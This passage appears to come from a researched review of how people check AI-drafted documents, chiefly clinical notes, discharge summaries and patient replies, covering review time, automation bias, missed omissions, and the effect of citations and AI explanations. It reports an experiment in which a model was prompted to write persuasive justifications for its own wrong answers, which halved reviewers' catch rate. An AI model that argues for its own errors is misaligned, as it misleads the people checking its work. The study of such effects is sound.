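Evidence from people fits the same pattern but has other explanations. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some training in using it, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Lijo calculates that the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer would take less than about 47 minutes to fix later. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment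 had few consequences for them.

### How much of an output a person has to inspect

Lijo's model treats a draft as one item to search. In practice, a reviewer can check some claims and skip others, so the work of reviewing an output also depends on what share of it a person must inspect.

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated this share for six financial services tasks, including copying terms from fund documents into fixed fields, screening names against a list, checking whether account balances add up, and summarising long filings. Four models did each task in three configurations. In the plain configuration, the model just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline when the document didn't support an answer. In the third, it did all of this, then reread its output against the source and corrected it. Ahuja scored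 5,093 elements, which are similar to claims, across all the runs.

Ahuja calculated, without using human reviewers, how many elements a reviewer would have to inspect to leave no more than 1% of all elements wrong. The imagined reviewer starts with the least confident answers and stops at a set confidence level. Ahuja chose that level using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Ahuja seems to assume that the reviewer corrects every error in the elements they inspect.

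| Configuration | Share to inspect | Error limit held | Accuracy before review | Model's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 96.2% | 9.7 s |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 94.8% | 11.9 s |
| Citations, confidence and a second pass | 44% | 16 of 20 | 94.8% | 22.1 s |

The 100% figure follows from the rule, not from observing reviewers. A plain output has no confidence scores, so the imagined reviewer can't choose what to skip. A doctor reading a raw discharge summary would choose anyway, for example by checking the doses and skimming the social history. Inspecting 37.5% of the plain output would have been enough, but a reviewer couldn't have known in advance which parts to inspect.

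The second pass broke the error limit in 4 of 20 cases, and the configuration with citations and confidence broke it in 3 of 20. A difference of one case could easily be chance, so these results don't support Ahuja's conclusion that only the second pass breaks the limit. There is some other evidence that 44% is too low, since even a reviewer with perfect hindsight would have had to inspect 47% of that output on average.

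The saving comes from the confidence scores, not the citations. Citations shorten the time needed to check each element, but Ahuja didn't measure that time. A reviewer who inspects 49% of an output, with a source beside each element, might therefore save much more than half the review time.

The greater problem for discharge summaries is that the confidence scores were weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ahuja measured this on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.63 with citations and confidence, and 0.65 with the second pass. For summaries of real filings, the task most like a discharge summary, it was only 0.52. A doctor who used scores like these to skip 20 of the 40 claims would be choosing them almost at random.

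The models did much better at copying terms into fixed fields, where every model got every element right in every configuration. But the documents for that task, and for three of the other five, were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. The results suggest that the share of output a person can skip reviewing varies more with the task than with the amount of checking software around the model.

### Times from real work

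Review time limits how much AI can speed up work, even when the drafts are perfect. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to assess a finished one. If a model produced flawless work instantly and an expert still reviewed all of it, the expert would finish at most 3.7 times as fast.

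Most studies of actual reviewers have found smaller savings, or none. Replies to patients' online messages are a common test. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 2026 university announcement, warns that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing, but the study behind it didn't time anyone. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained models on nearly all of the 146,000 conversations they collected and tested drafts on a few hundred messages. A judge model compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply.

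The best drafts reduced the estimated amount of editing by 25–26%. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guessed in the announcement that editing 75% of a message might take longer than writing it, and that drafts would help substantially only when doctors edited less than 30%. If he is right, even the best drafts would save little or no time.

But the estimate of editing work is probably too high. Using one clinician's reply as the draft for another reduced the editing by only 24%. Much of the estimated editing therefore reflects how differently clinicians write, and a doctor may be happy to send a sound reply that they would have worded differently. Burdick also said colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

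The amount of editing can also understate the thinking involved. A 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft discussed the drug and her diet, and a physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. The edit was short, but the physician had to think about the case independently to see that the question was missing. Such omissions were common. Questions about symptoms appeared in 2% of replies from models without special adaptation and in 36% of replies from clinicians.

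Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, did measure time, using the computer logs of a Dutch hospital. The study covered 919 replies by 100 doctors, who could start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. The median times were:

| | Before starting the reply | Writing or editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
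| Draft, at least 10% kept | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Draft, less than 10% kept | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

The drafts saved doctors some writing but gave them more to read, and total time showed no statistically significant difference between replies written from scratch and those based on a useful draft. Median time was longest when doctors discarded nearly all of the draft. The doctors chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the three groups may also have differed. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which access to drafts likewise increased primary care doctors' reading time and left their reply time unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt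 their burden had fallen.

For discharge documents, the best evidence is a small randomised trial in Kyoto. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, had 17 doctors write discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote the documents themselves from a template. Editing a draft summary took about a minute less than writing one, which took around seven minutes. Editing a draft referral took about 53 seconds more than writing one, which took less than three minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant.

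However, blinded specialists rated documents higher when doctors edited a draft than when they wrote from scratch. Summaries scored 7.8 out of 10 when edited and 6.9 when written from scratch, and referrals scored 8.0 and 6.8. Only the difference for referrals was significant in the main analysis. Unedited drafts scored lowest, at 6.0 for summaries and 5.3 for referrals. Editing therefore produced better documents, though it didn't clearly save time. Only one specialist rated each case, so the scores are less certain than the times.

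Editing time was also similar with AI tools that listen to consultations and draft the notes. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 164 emergency clinicians who used both methods spent a median of 19.2 minutes actively editing each AI-assisted note and 18.4 minutes on each conventional one, a difference that was not significant. They finished the AI-assisted notes hours earlier, apparently because they started them sooner. *For the record*, a review of such tools, reports that few studies measure the burden of editing.

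Checking also takes up part of the time that people say AI saves them. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who reported saving time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

Most of the timed drafts came from models much weaker than those of late 2026, and better drafts should need less editing. But they still take time to read, and reading used up the time the Dutch doctors had saved. None of these studies compared a raw draft with a checked output. The Kyoto drafts were partly constrained, because software filled a fixed template from the record, but the doctors got no links to the evidence. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. It timed people as they judged AI answers with the full document, retrieved passages or an AI explanation.

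### More output than reviewers can read

AI also changes how much there is to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The developers submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. By April 2026, ten months after the order, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of requests per reviewer had about doubled.

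The company kept up mainly by reviewing less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total volume grew, the number of requests with such comments still rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month both before and after. Most of the additional work went into approvals without comment, which roughly doubled.

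After adjusting for size, author and month, He and colleagues also found that requests written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. That time can include waiting in a queue, so it measures delay rather than effort.

The company didn't have to withdraw changes more often, and developers weren't clearly fixing more bugs after AI-written changes. This is some evidence that the lighter review did no immediate harm. But these measures miss problems that develop slowly and errors nobody has noticed, and software teams can run automatic tests that have no equivalent for a discharge plan. A hospital that requires a doctor's signature on every summary also can't leave a third of them without human review. If its doctors run out of time, they will probably approve more summaries without comment.

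Naito expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C. Here V is the number of outputs that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time each needs for a proper review, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L exceeds C, some outputs go unreviewed or all of them get less time than they need. There is evidence of the second outcome in patent examination. When examiners' promotions came with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

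With this limit on reviewers' time, fewer errors in the draft do lead to a better final document, which changes one of the conclusions from Lijo's model. Suppose a ward discharges 20 patients a day and its doctors have two hours in total to check the summaries, or six minutes per summary. The raw drafts in the earlier example need 12.3 minutes each, so proper review would take more than four hours. If the doctors spend only six minutes on each, errors remain in 3.0% of summaries instead of 0.85%. With an error rate of 2%, each summary needs only 4.3 minutes, so the doctors can finish within the two hours and the figure returns to 0.85%. Making errors twice as easy to find helps about as much. The best checking time would still exceed the limit, at 7.9 minutes, but a six-minute review would leave errors in only 0.9% of summaries.

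Naito is most concerned about growing volume. If the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring and training add a fixed number of hours, the load eventually exceeds the capacity, however large the initial margin. With a constant capacity and a load that grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more, since halving the rate to 15% would nearly double the remaining time.

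Naito assumed the growth rates in this argument and hasn't fitted it to any institution's records. It also applies only where people can submit as much as they like, as in courts, patent offices and scientific journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. A hospital, by contrast, doesn't discharge more patients because letters have become easier to write. If links and automated checks shorten its reviews, the benefit can last as long as managers don't respond by giving doctors less time. Courts and journals may also need to limit submissions, as the preprint server arXiv did in 2026 by restricting each person to two a month.

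## What reviewers miss in raw drafts

In Lijo's worked example, a reviewer who spends 12 minutes on a raw draft catches 92% of the errors that matter. In one of the few experiments in which doctors reviewed AI drafts, they caught about a third. Lijo's example assumes that the reviewer searches steadily, knows how common errors are and takes the full 12 minutes, but a doctor with a queue of messages may do none of these.

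### Four errors in eighteen messages

Biro and colleagues published the experiment in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 invented patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained errors. Two summaries, Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, together give a rough result for each of those four drafts.

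| Error in the draft | Physicians who missed it |
|---|---|
| Took a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug | 15 of 20 |
| Didn't recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot | About 13 of 20 |
| Gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | About 13 of 20 |
| Misspelled the name of a drug | About 13 of 20 |

The last three figures are estimates. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and physicians missed two thirds of the four errors on average, so the number who missed each of these three can't be much higher than 13. Only one physician corrected all four drafts.

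Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text but left the error in.

Of the four errors, only the vaccination advice clearly required the physicians to look something up. The misspelled drug name was in the draft itself. The child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. The physicians already had the evidence for the two missed emergencies, so links to sources would probably not have helped much. They needed to think about what was wrong with the patient before accepting the draft's answer.

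After the test, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, although all but one had sent at least one error.

The experiment was small, and the physicians had never met the patients. Physicians might read more carefully when a real patient of theirs could be harmed, or less carefully at the end of a long day. No group wrote replies from scratch or reviewed a colleague's drafts, so the results can't show how many misses happened because the text came from an AI.

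### Following wrong advice

Doctors also make more mistakes when an AI gives them bad advice, even after training in how to judge its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the model's normal recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

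Graders who didn't know which advice a physician had received scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% of those with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model.

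These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the flawed group received sound advice on three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the flawed group's first-choice diagnosis was right only about 62% of the time on the other three. Physicians would still have avoided the planted error more often than not.

This trial measured reliance on advice, which is related to proofreading but different. The physicians had to produce their own diagnosis and could ignore the model, whereas a reviewer has to find the errors in a finished text. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a chatbot would probably also accept it in a drafted letter, but the trial can't show whether the same doctor would notice a wrong apixaban dose.

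The comparison group received good advice instead of none, so the trial can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have done alone. The training didn't solve the problem, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had taken the course.

### How much experience helps

Experience seems to protect reviewers, but studies disagree about how much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

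*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test in which nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge). The table shows how often radiologists were right in each study. For the brain scans, it includes only those with a false AI finding.

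| Experience | Mammograms, correct suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Inexperienced radiologists did badly in both studies when the AI was wrong. Very experienced ones lost nearly half of their accuracy on the mammograms and none on the brain scans. The brain scan result rests on only 30 readings per group, so it could be partly luck. The aneurysm software also pointed to a specific spot, which an expert could inspect and recognise as normal, while the mammogram AI gave only one overall rating.

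In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with pathologists, experience also seemed to reduce reliance on the AI. Reliance increased under time pressure and when the pathologists felt more confident in their decisions, so confident reviewers aren't necessarily safer.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul edited AI drafts of discharge notes for the same 50 cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians deleted them, but the least experienced one left them in. This matters because junior doctors often write discharge summaries.

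### What clinicians change in real notes

Most of the field evidence comes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. During a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used one to draft 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports editing data for 960 of them. Physicians left 14.9% of these unchanged, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words.

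An unchanged note may have been a good one. The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit, and had no concerns about 68% of them. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and real information that was misattributed or didn't belong in 9.3%. In 5.3%, they found an error they thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft contained the false statement that a patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

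These figures include only the errors the physicians noticed. They can't give a catch rate, because nobody compared the drafts with the recordings to count the errors the physicians missed.

The amount of editing is a poor guide to the number of errors. Some physicians changed an average of 2% of the words and others 69%. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, about four times as many as family doctors, though both groups rated the drafts about equally good. Much of this editing must have reflected style or what each specialty expects in a note.

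In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes that 73 clinicians had edited at another California hospital system. They classified 713 edits by content, and one edit could fall into several categories.

| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
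| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Tone and stated certainty | 7.2% |

Clinicians therefore change clinical facts as well as wording. One corrected an epilepsy drug from "one pump" twice a day to 500 mg twice a day. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to", or a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. But Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct, and they sampled only edited notes.

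The same group interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Several described drafts that assigned one person's history to another, such as a spouse's transplant to the patient. One complained that the software turned "possibly this" into a definite diagnosis. Clinicians also had to add negative findings, such as a symptom the patient had denied. They knew about these problems because they had been in the room, unlike the physicians in Biro's experiment.

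Clinicians who use general chatbots don't always read the output closely. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital. Of these, 56 used such tools for documentation at least weekly, mainly for letters and discharge summaries. On average, these users said they checked 70.3% of outputs line by line, and 64.3% of them had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. People may overstate how carefully they check, so the true share of outputs checked line by line is probably lower.

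### Why omissions are hardest to see

A reviewer often has to notice an omission from memory, because there is no claim on the page to check. But a doctor who reviews notes at the end of a clinic may have seen ten more patients since the consultation.

A missing fact is hard to notice because the draft reads just as well without it. An expert quoted in The Hospitalist said that AI scribes tend to fill gaps with plausible language, which can hide what is missing. In the 82-year-old's summary, "she recovered well on antibiotics and went home" sounds complete, so a reader would have no reason to wonder about a tuberculosis culture.

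There is less direct evidence that reviewers miss omissions more often than other errors. In Biro's experiment, five of the 20 physicians noticed that the reply about the sick child left out the real danger, while about seven caught each of the other errors. A difference of two physicians on one message proves little, but it is consistent with the finding in *Critical or Compliant?* that people have more trouble with omissions than with contradictions or inventions.

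Researchers also disagree about how common omissions are. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. They found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of the 565 notes, and these errors included physical examinations recorded in notes of telephone calls. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54–86% in the earlier audits they cite.

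They argue that different standards for what counts as an error could explain a gap of this size. When they gave the same AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Clinicians also apply different standards. Lin and colleagues asked two clinicians to judge possible omissions in 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, but both agreed on only 2.8, so half of the omissions that one would have wanted to fix were acceptable to the other. A reviewer who leaves such an item out may have decided that it doesn't belong in the letter rather than overlooked it.

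Omissions may also do less harm on average than invented sentences. *For the record* reports that 16.7% of omissions could have caused major harm, compared with 44% of invented sentences. Leaving out the pending tuberculosis culture would be one of the serious omissions.

### Why a wrong draft looks right

Readers often use writing quality as a clue to how careful the writer was. A badly transcribed sentence makes a doctor stop, but a language model writes a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. Fluency therefore plausibly causes reviewers to miss errors, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no clinical studies that tested this directly. An experiment could do so by giving doctors the same errors in polished and clumsy text.

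Anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgements towards it, has better support. The six physicians in Seoul wrote their own discharge notes for all 50 cases before they saw the AI drafts, then edited the drafts after an hour's break. Song and colleagues measured how similar the wording of the edited notes was to each earlier version, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity averaged 0.83 to the AI draft and 0.69 to the physician's own note. Only one of the six physicians edited the drafts into notes that were about as similar to their own as to the AI's.

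This result is partly due to the task, since people who edit a text keep most of its words. The drafts were also good, so the physicians may have kept them for sound reasons. A measure of meaning showed a much smaller difference, 0.97 against 0.93. The physicians mostly adopted the AI's wording for content they would have included anyway.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign of anchoring in real consultations. Some physicians had help from a chatbot before they saw the patient, and a classifier couldn't distinguish their notes from those of physicians without it. The physicians examined the patients and wrote their own conclusions, so the chatbot probably influenced them less than a draft they only had to sign would have. The classifier might also have missed subtle effects, or effects that occurred only when the chatbot's advice was wrong.

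Reviewers also miss errors because accepting a dose that looks normal is easier than looking up the evidence. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes research by Skitka and colleagues, who concluded that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information.

Reviewers have to interpret the evidence independently as well as find it. The same article cites a study of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians had the recordings available, but in about a quarter of cases they accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

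A doctor who writes a letter from scratch must decide what is wrong with the patient and what the next doctor needs to know. A reviewer can skip these decisions because the draft already contains an answer. That may be why physicians who knew the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis approved a reply that treated a child's illness as a stomach bug. They could check whether the advice was reasonable for a stomach bug without asking whether the child had one.

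Having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's may help, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone before seeing a model's answer, and some still gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Physicians did better with AI in either order than with conventional resources, so seeing the AI first doesn't always do harm. But an average improvement can hide errors in the cases where the AI was wrong.

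### Review still removes errors, and people make them too

Human review still catches many errors. *For the record* cites a study of notes made with speech recognition in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues with 200 reports that contained planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior colleagues caught 80.0%.

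These rates are far above the one third in Biro's experiment, but the tasks were easier in two ways. The radiologists were looking for errors, while Biro's physicians were answering messages. Many of the errors were also visible in the text, as when a report mentions the left kidney in one line and the right in the next. Speech recognition likewise tends to produce wrong words that don't fit the sentence. Reviewers seem to be good at finding errors that are apparent from the text alone.

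AI assistance can also improve decisions overall while causing some new errors. The 46 physicians in the false-reliance study gave 736 answers, of which 70.8% were right when they worked alone and 82.6% with the model's help, a net gain of about 87 correct answers. A hospital that looked only at the new errors would reject a tool that corrected more answers than it made wrong.

Clinicians who write without AI also leave things out and get things wrong. Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 AI drafts. When they checked the physicians' own notes for the same items, 21 of 36 lacked them too. Independent specialists rated the physicians' own notes lowest for completeness and correctness, the edited drafts higher, and the unedited drafts slightly higher still. In this study, the physicians' edits made the notes more concise but not more accurate. In the Kyoto trial, however, unedited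 drafts scored lowest, so the value of editing depends on how good the draft is.

Other comparisons are mixed:

- Raters in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found 11 inaccuracies in AI-written summaries of primary care records and about as many in those by clinicians.
- HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) covers a study in which notes from 11 AI scribes scored below those of 18 human note takers on five standard cases.
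- Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a blinded comparison of 100 discharge summaries. Overall quality was equivalent, but the AI versions contained more errors, mainly omissions, and reviewers rated them as potentially more harmful.

For patients, the relevant comparison is between a signed AI draft and a signed letter that a doctor wrote alone. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's own study, which found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. On those figures, reviewers would have to fix just over a third of the faulty AI notes to match physicians writing alone. Biro's physicians fixed about a third of the faulty messages. The two studies covered different documents and errors, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a reviewed raw draft could be about as reliable as a doctor's own work, and could fall short if reviewers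 became even slightly less careful.

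## How source passages, citations and AI explanations affect error detection

Reviewers might catch more of the errors in a raw draft if they had the evidence at hand. Checked output can supply that evidence by linking to the source or showing a passage from it next to the claim. Some products also add an AI-generated explanation of why the claim is right. In the most direct comparison so far, people caught about twice as many errors with passages as with explanations, although both made checking faster.

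### Passages and explanations compared

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with 162 members of the public at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. A language model had extracted five facts from each of three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced about 30% of these with plausible wrong answers that the model had also written. For example, one article reported that leaving food out for predators had cut their raids on the nests of a rare grouse from 53% to 22%. In the false version, the feeding had raised breeding success by 35%.

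Each participant judged 15 answers as correct or incorrect. One group of 54 people could search the full article. A second group saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third group read only an AI explanation.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
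| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| *Derived:* wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| *Derived:* correct answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows are not published figures, but they follow from the rows above. If c is the catch rate on wrong answers and h is the share of correct answers that people accept, then:

accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3c

acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − c)

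Subtracting the second line from the first eliminates h and gives c = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, that is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 40%. The 30% share of wrong answers is an average, but a true share of 28% or 32% would change the catch rates by only about two percentage points.

Irons and colleagues also compared the groups on the wrong answers alone, and the results fit these estimates. The explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the full-article group and 1.78 below the passage group. The seven-point gap between the passage and full-article groups is less certain because Irons and colleagues don't report a test of it.

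The difference is hard to see in overall accuracy, which didn't vary significantly across the three groups. The explanation group accepted nearly every answer, and because 70% of the answers were correct, this almost made up for the errors it missed.

Overall accuracy becomes more misleading as errors become rarer. Suppose only 5% of answers were wrong, and people caught errors and rejected correct answers at the same rates as before. Out of 1,000 answers, the explanation group would judge about 952 correctly and the passage group only about 840. But the explanation group would miss about 30 of the 50 errors, while the passage group would miss about 10 and wrongly reject about 150 correct answers. In a signed medical document, a false alarm usually means a second look, while a missed error can reach a patient.

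The explanations in this experiment were one-sided. The researchers prompted a model to justify every answer, right or wrong, but told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The same model wrote both the answers and the explanations. It sometimes produced an argument against a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. A checker with neutral instructions would presumably have helped people more. The 40% catch rate is therefore most relevant to products in which a model justifies its own draft.

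Explanations also increased people's trust in the AI that had written the answers. The explanation group rated its trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the full-article group and 4.3 for the passage group. But the explanation group trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the articles or passages. An explanation could therefore lead a reviewer to trust a draft too much, even if the reviewer trusts the explanation no more than a source passage.

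All three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as the location of a study. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They also did somewhat better than people with passages, but that difference could be chance. The passage group accepted fewer of these longer answers than the full-article group, perhaps because three paragraphs often weren't enough to confirm them. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than the main results. Discharge summaries pose a similar problem, because a doctor can check the apixaban dose against one chart entry but would need a week of notes to check "she recovered well on antibiotics."

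### Showing evidence or giving a verdict

People usually perform better when software gathers information for them, but when it also recommends a decision, they tend to think less about the problem and become worse at noticing the software's mistakes. Irons and colleagues use this distinction, which comes from older research on automation, to explain their results.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the two kinds of help separately in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked online workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of about 72 workers saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was low. Its verdicts on these were right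 only 60.5% of the time.

Some workers saw the search results and quotations but not the assistant's verdict. When the verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy to 79.3%, from 71.3% for workers without help. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, which is no real difference.

Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised workers' accuracy to about 86% on the sentences it judged correctly. But on the sentences it misjudged, workers did significantly worse than they would have alone, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing only an overall verdict did no statistically significant harm, but adding the assistant's reasoning or a confidence score to it did.

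The quotations may have stayed useful because the assistant could find the right page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. They wouldn't offer the same protection if the search had gone wrong, for example by returning the outdated apixaban entry.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, made workers less accurate than they were with no help. Professional reviewers have had far more practice than these workers, so they may gain less from evidence and lose more from verdicts.

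Jain and colleagues also showed workers two opposing explanations, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Workers no longer relied on the assistant too much, but they did no better than without it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had tested a similar idea with explanations from ChatGPT. Jain and colleagues say such explanations make people less likely to follow bad advice but more likely to reject good advice.

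Explanations don't always make people rely too much on AI. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants saw a claim with an AI's verdict and stated certainty, and could open two passages of evidence. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants often used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Every group saw a verdict, so the study can't show the verdict's own effect. But it suggests that people in the CSIRO experiment missed so many errors partly because they had no passage to check the explanation against.

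### Opening a citation, reading it in place or only noticing it

A citation gives a reviewer evidence only if the reviewer reads the source. Some reviewers open it and others read a passage that the software displays beside the claim, but many only notice that a citation exists.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 members of the public eight factual questions that most people can't answer from memory. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers included an explanation, three links to relevant web pages, or both. The table shows how often participants then answered correctly.

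| What Theta provided | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

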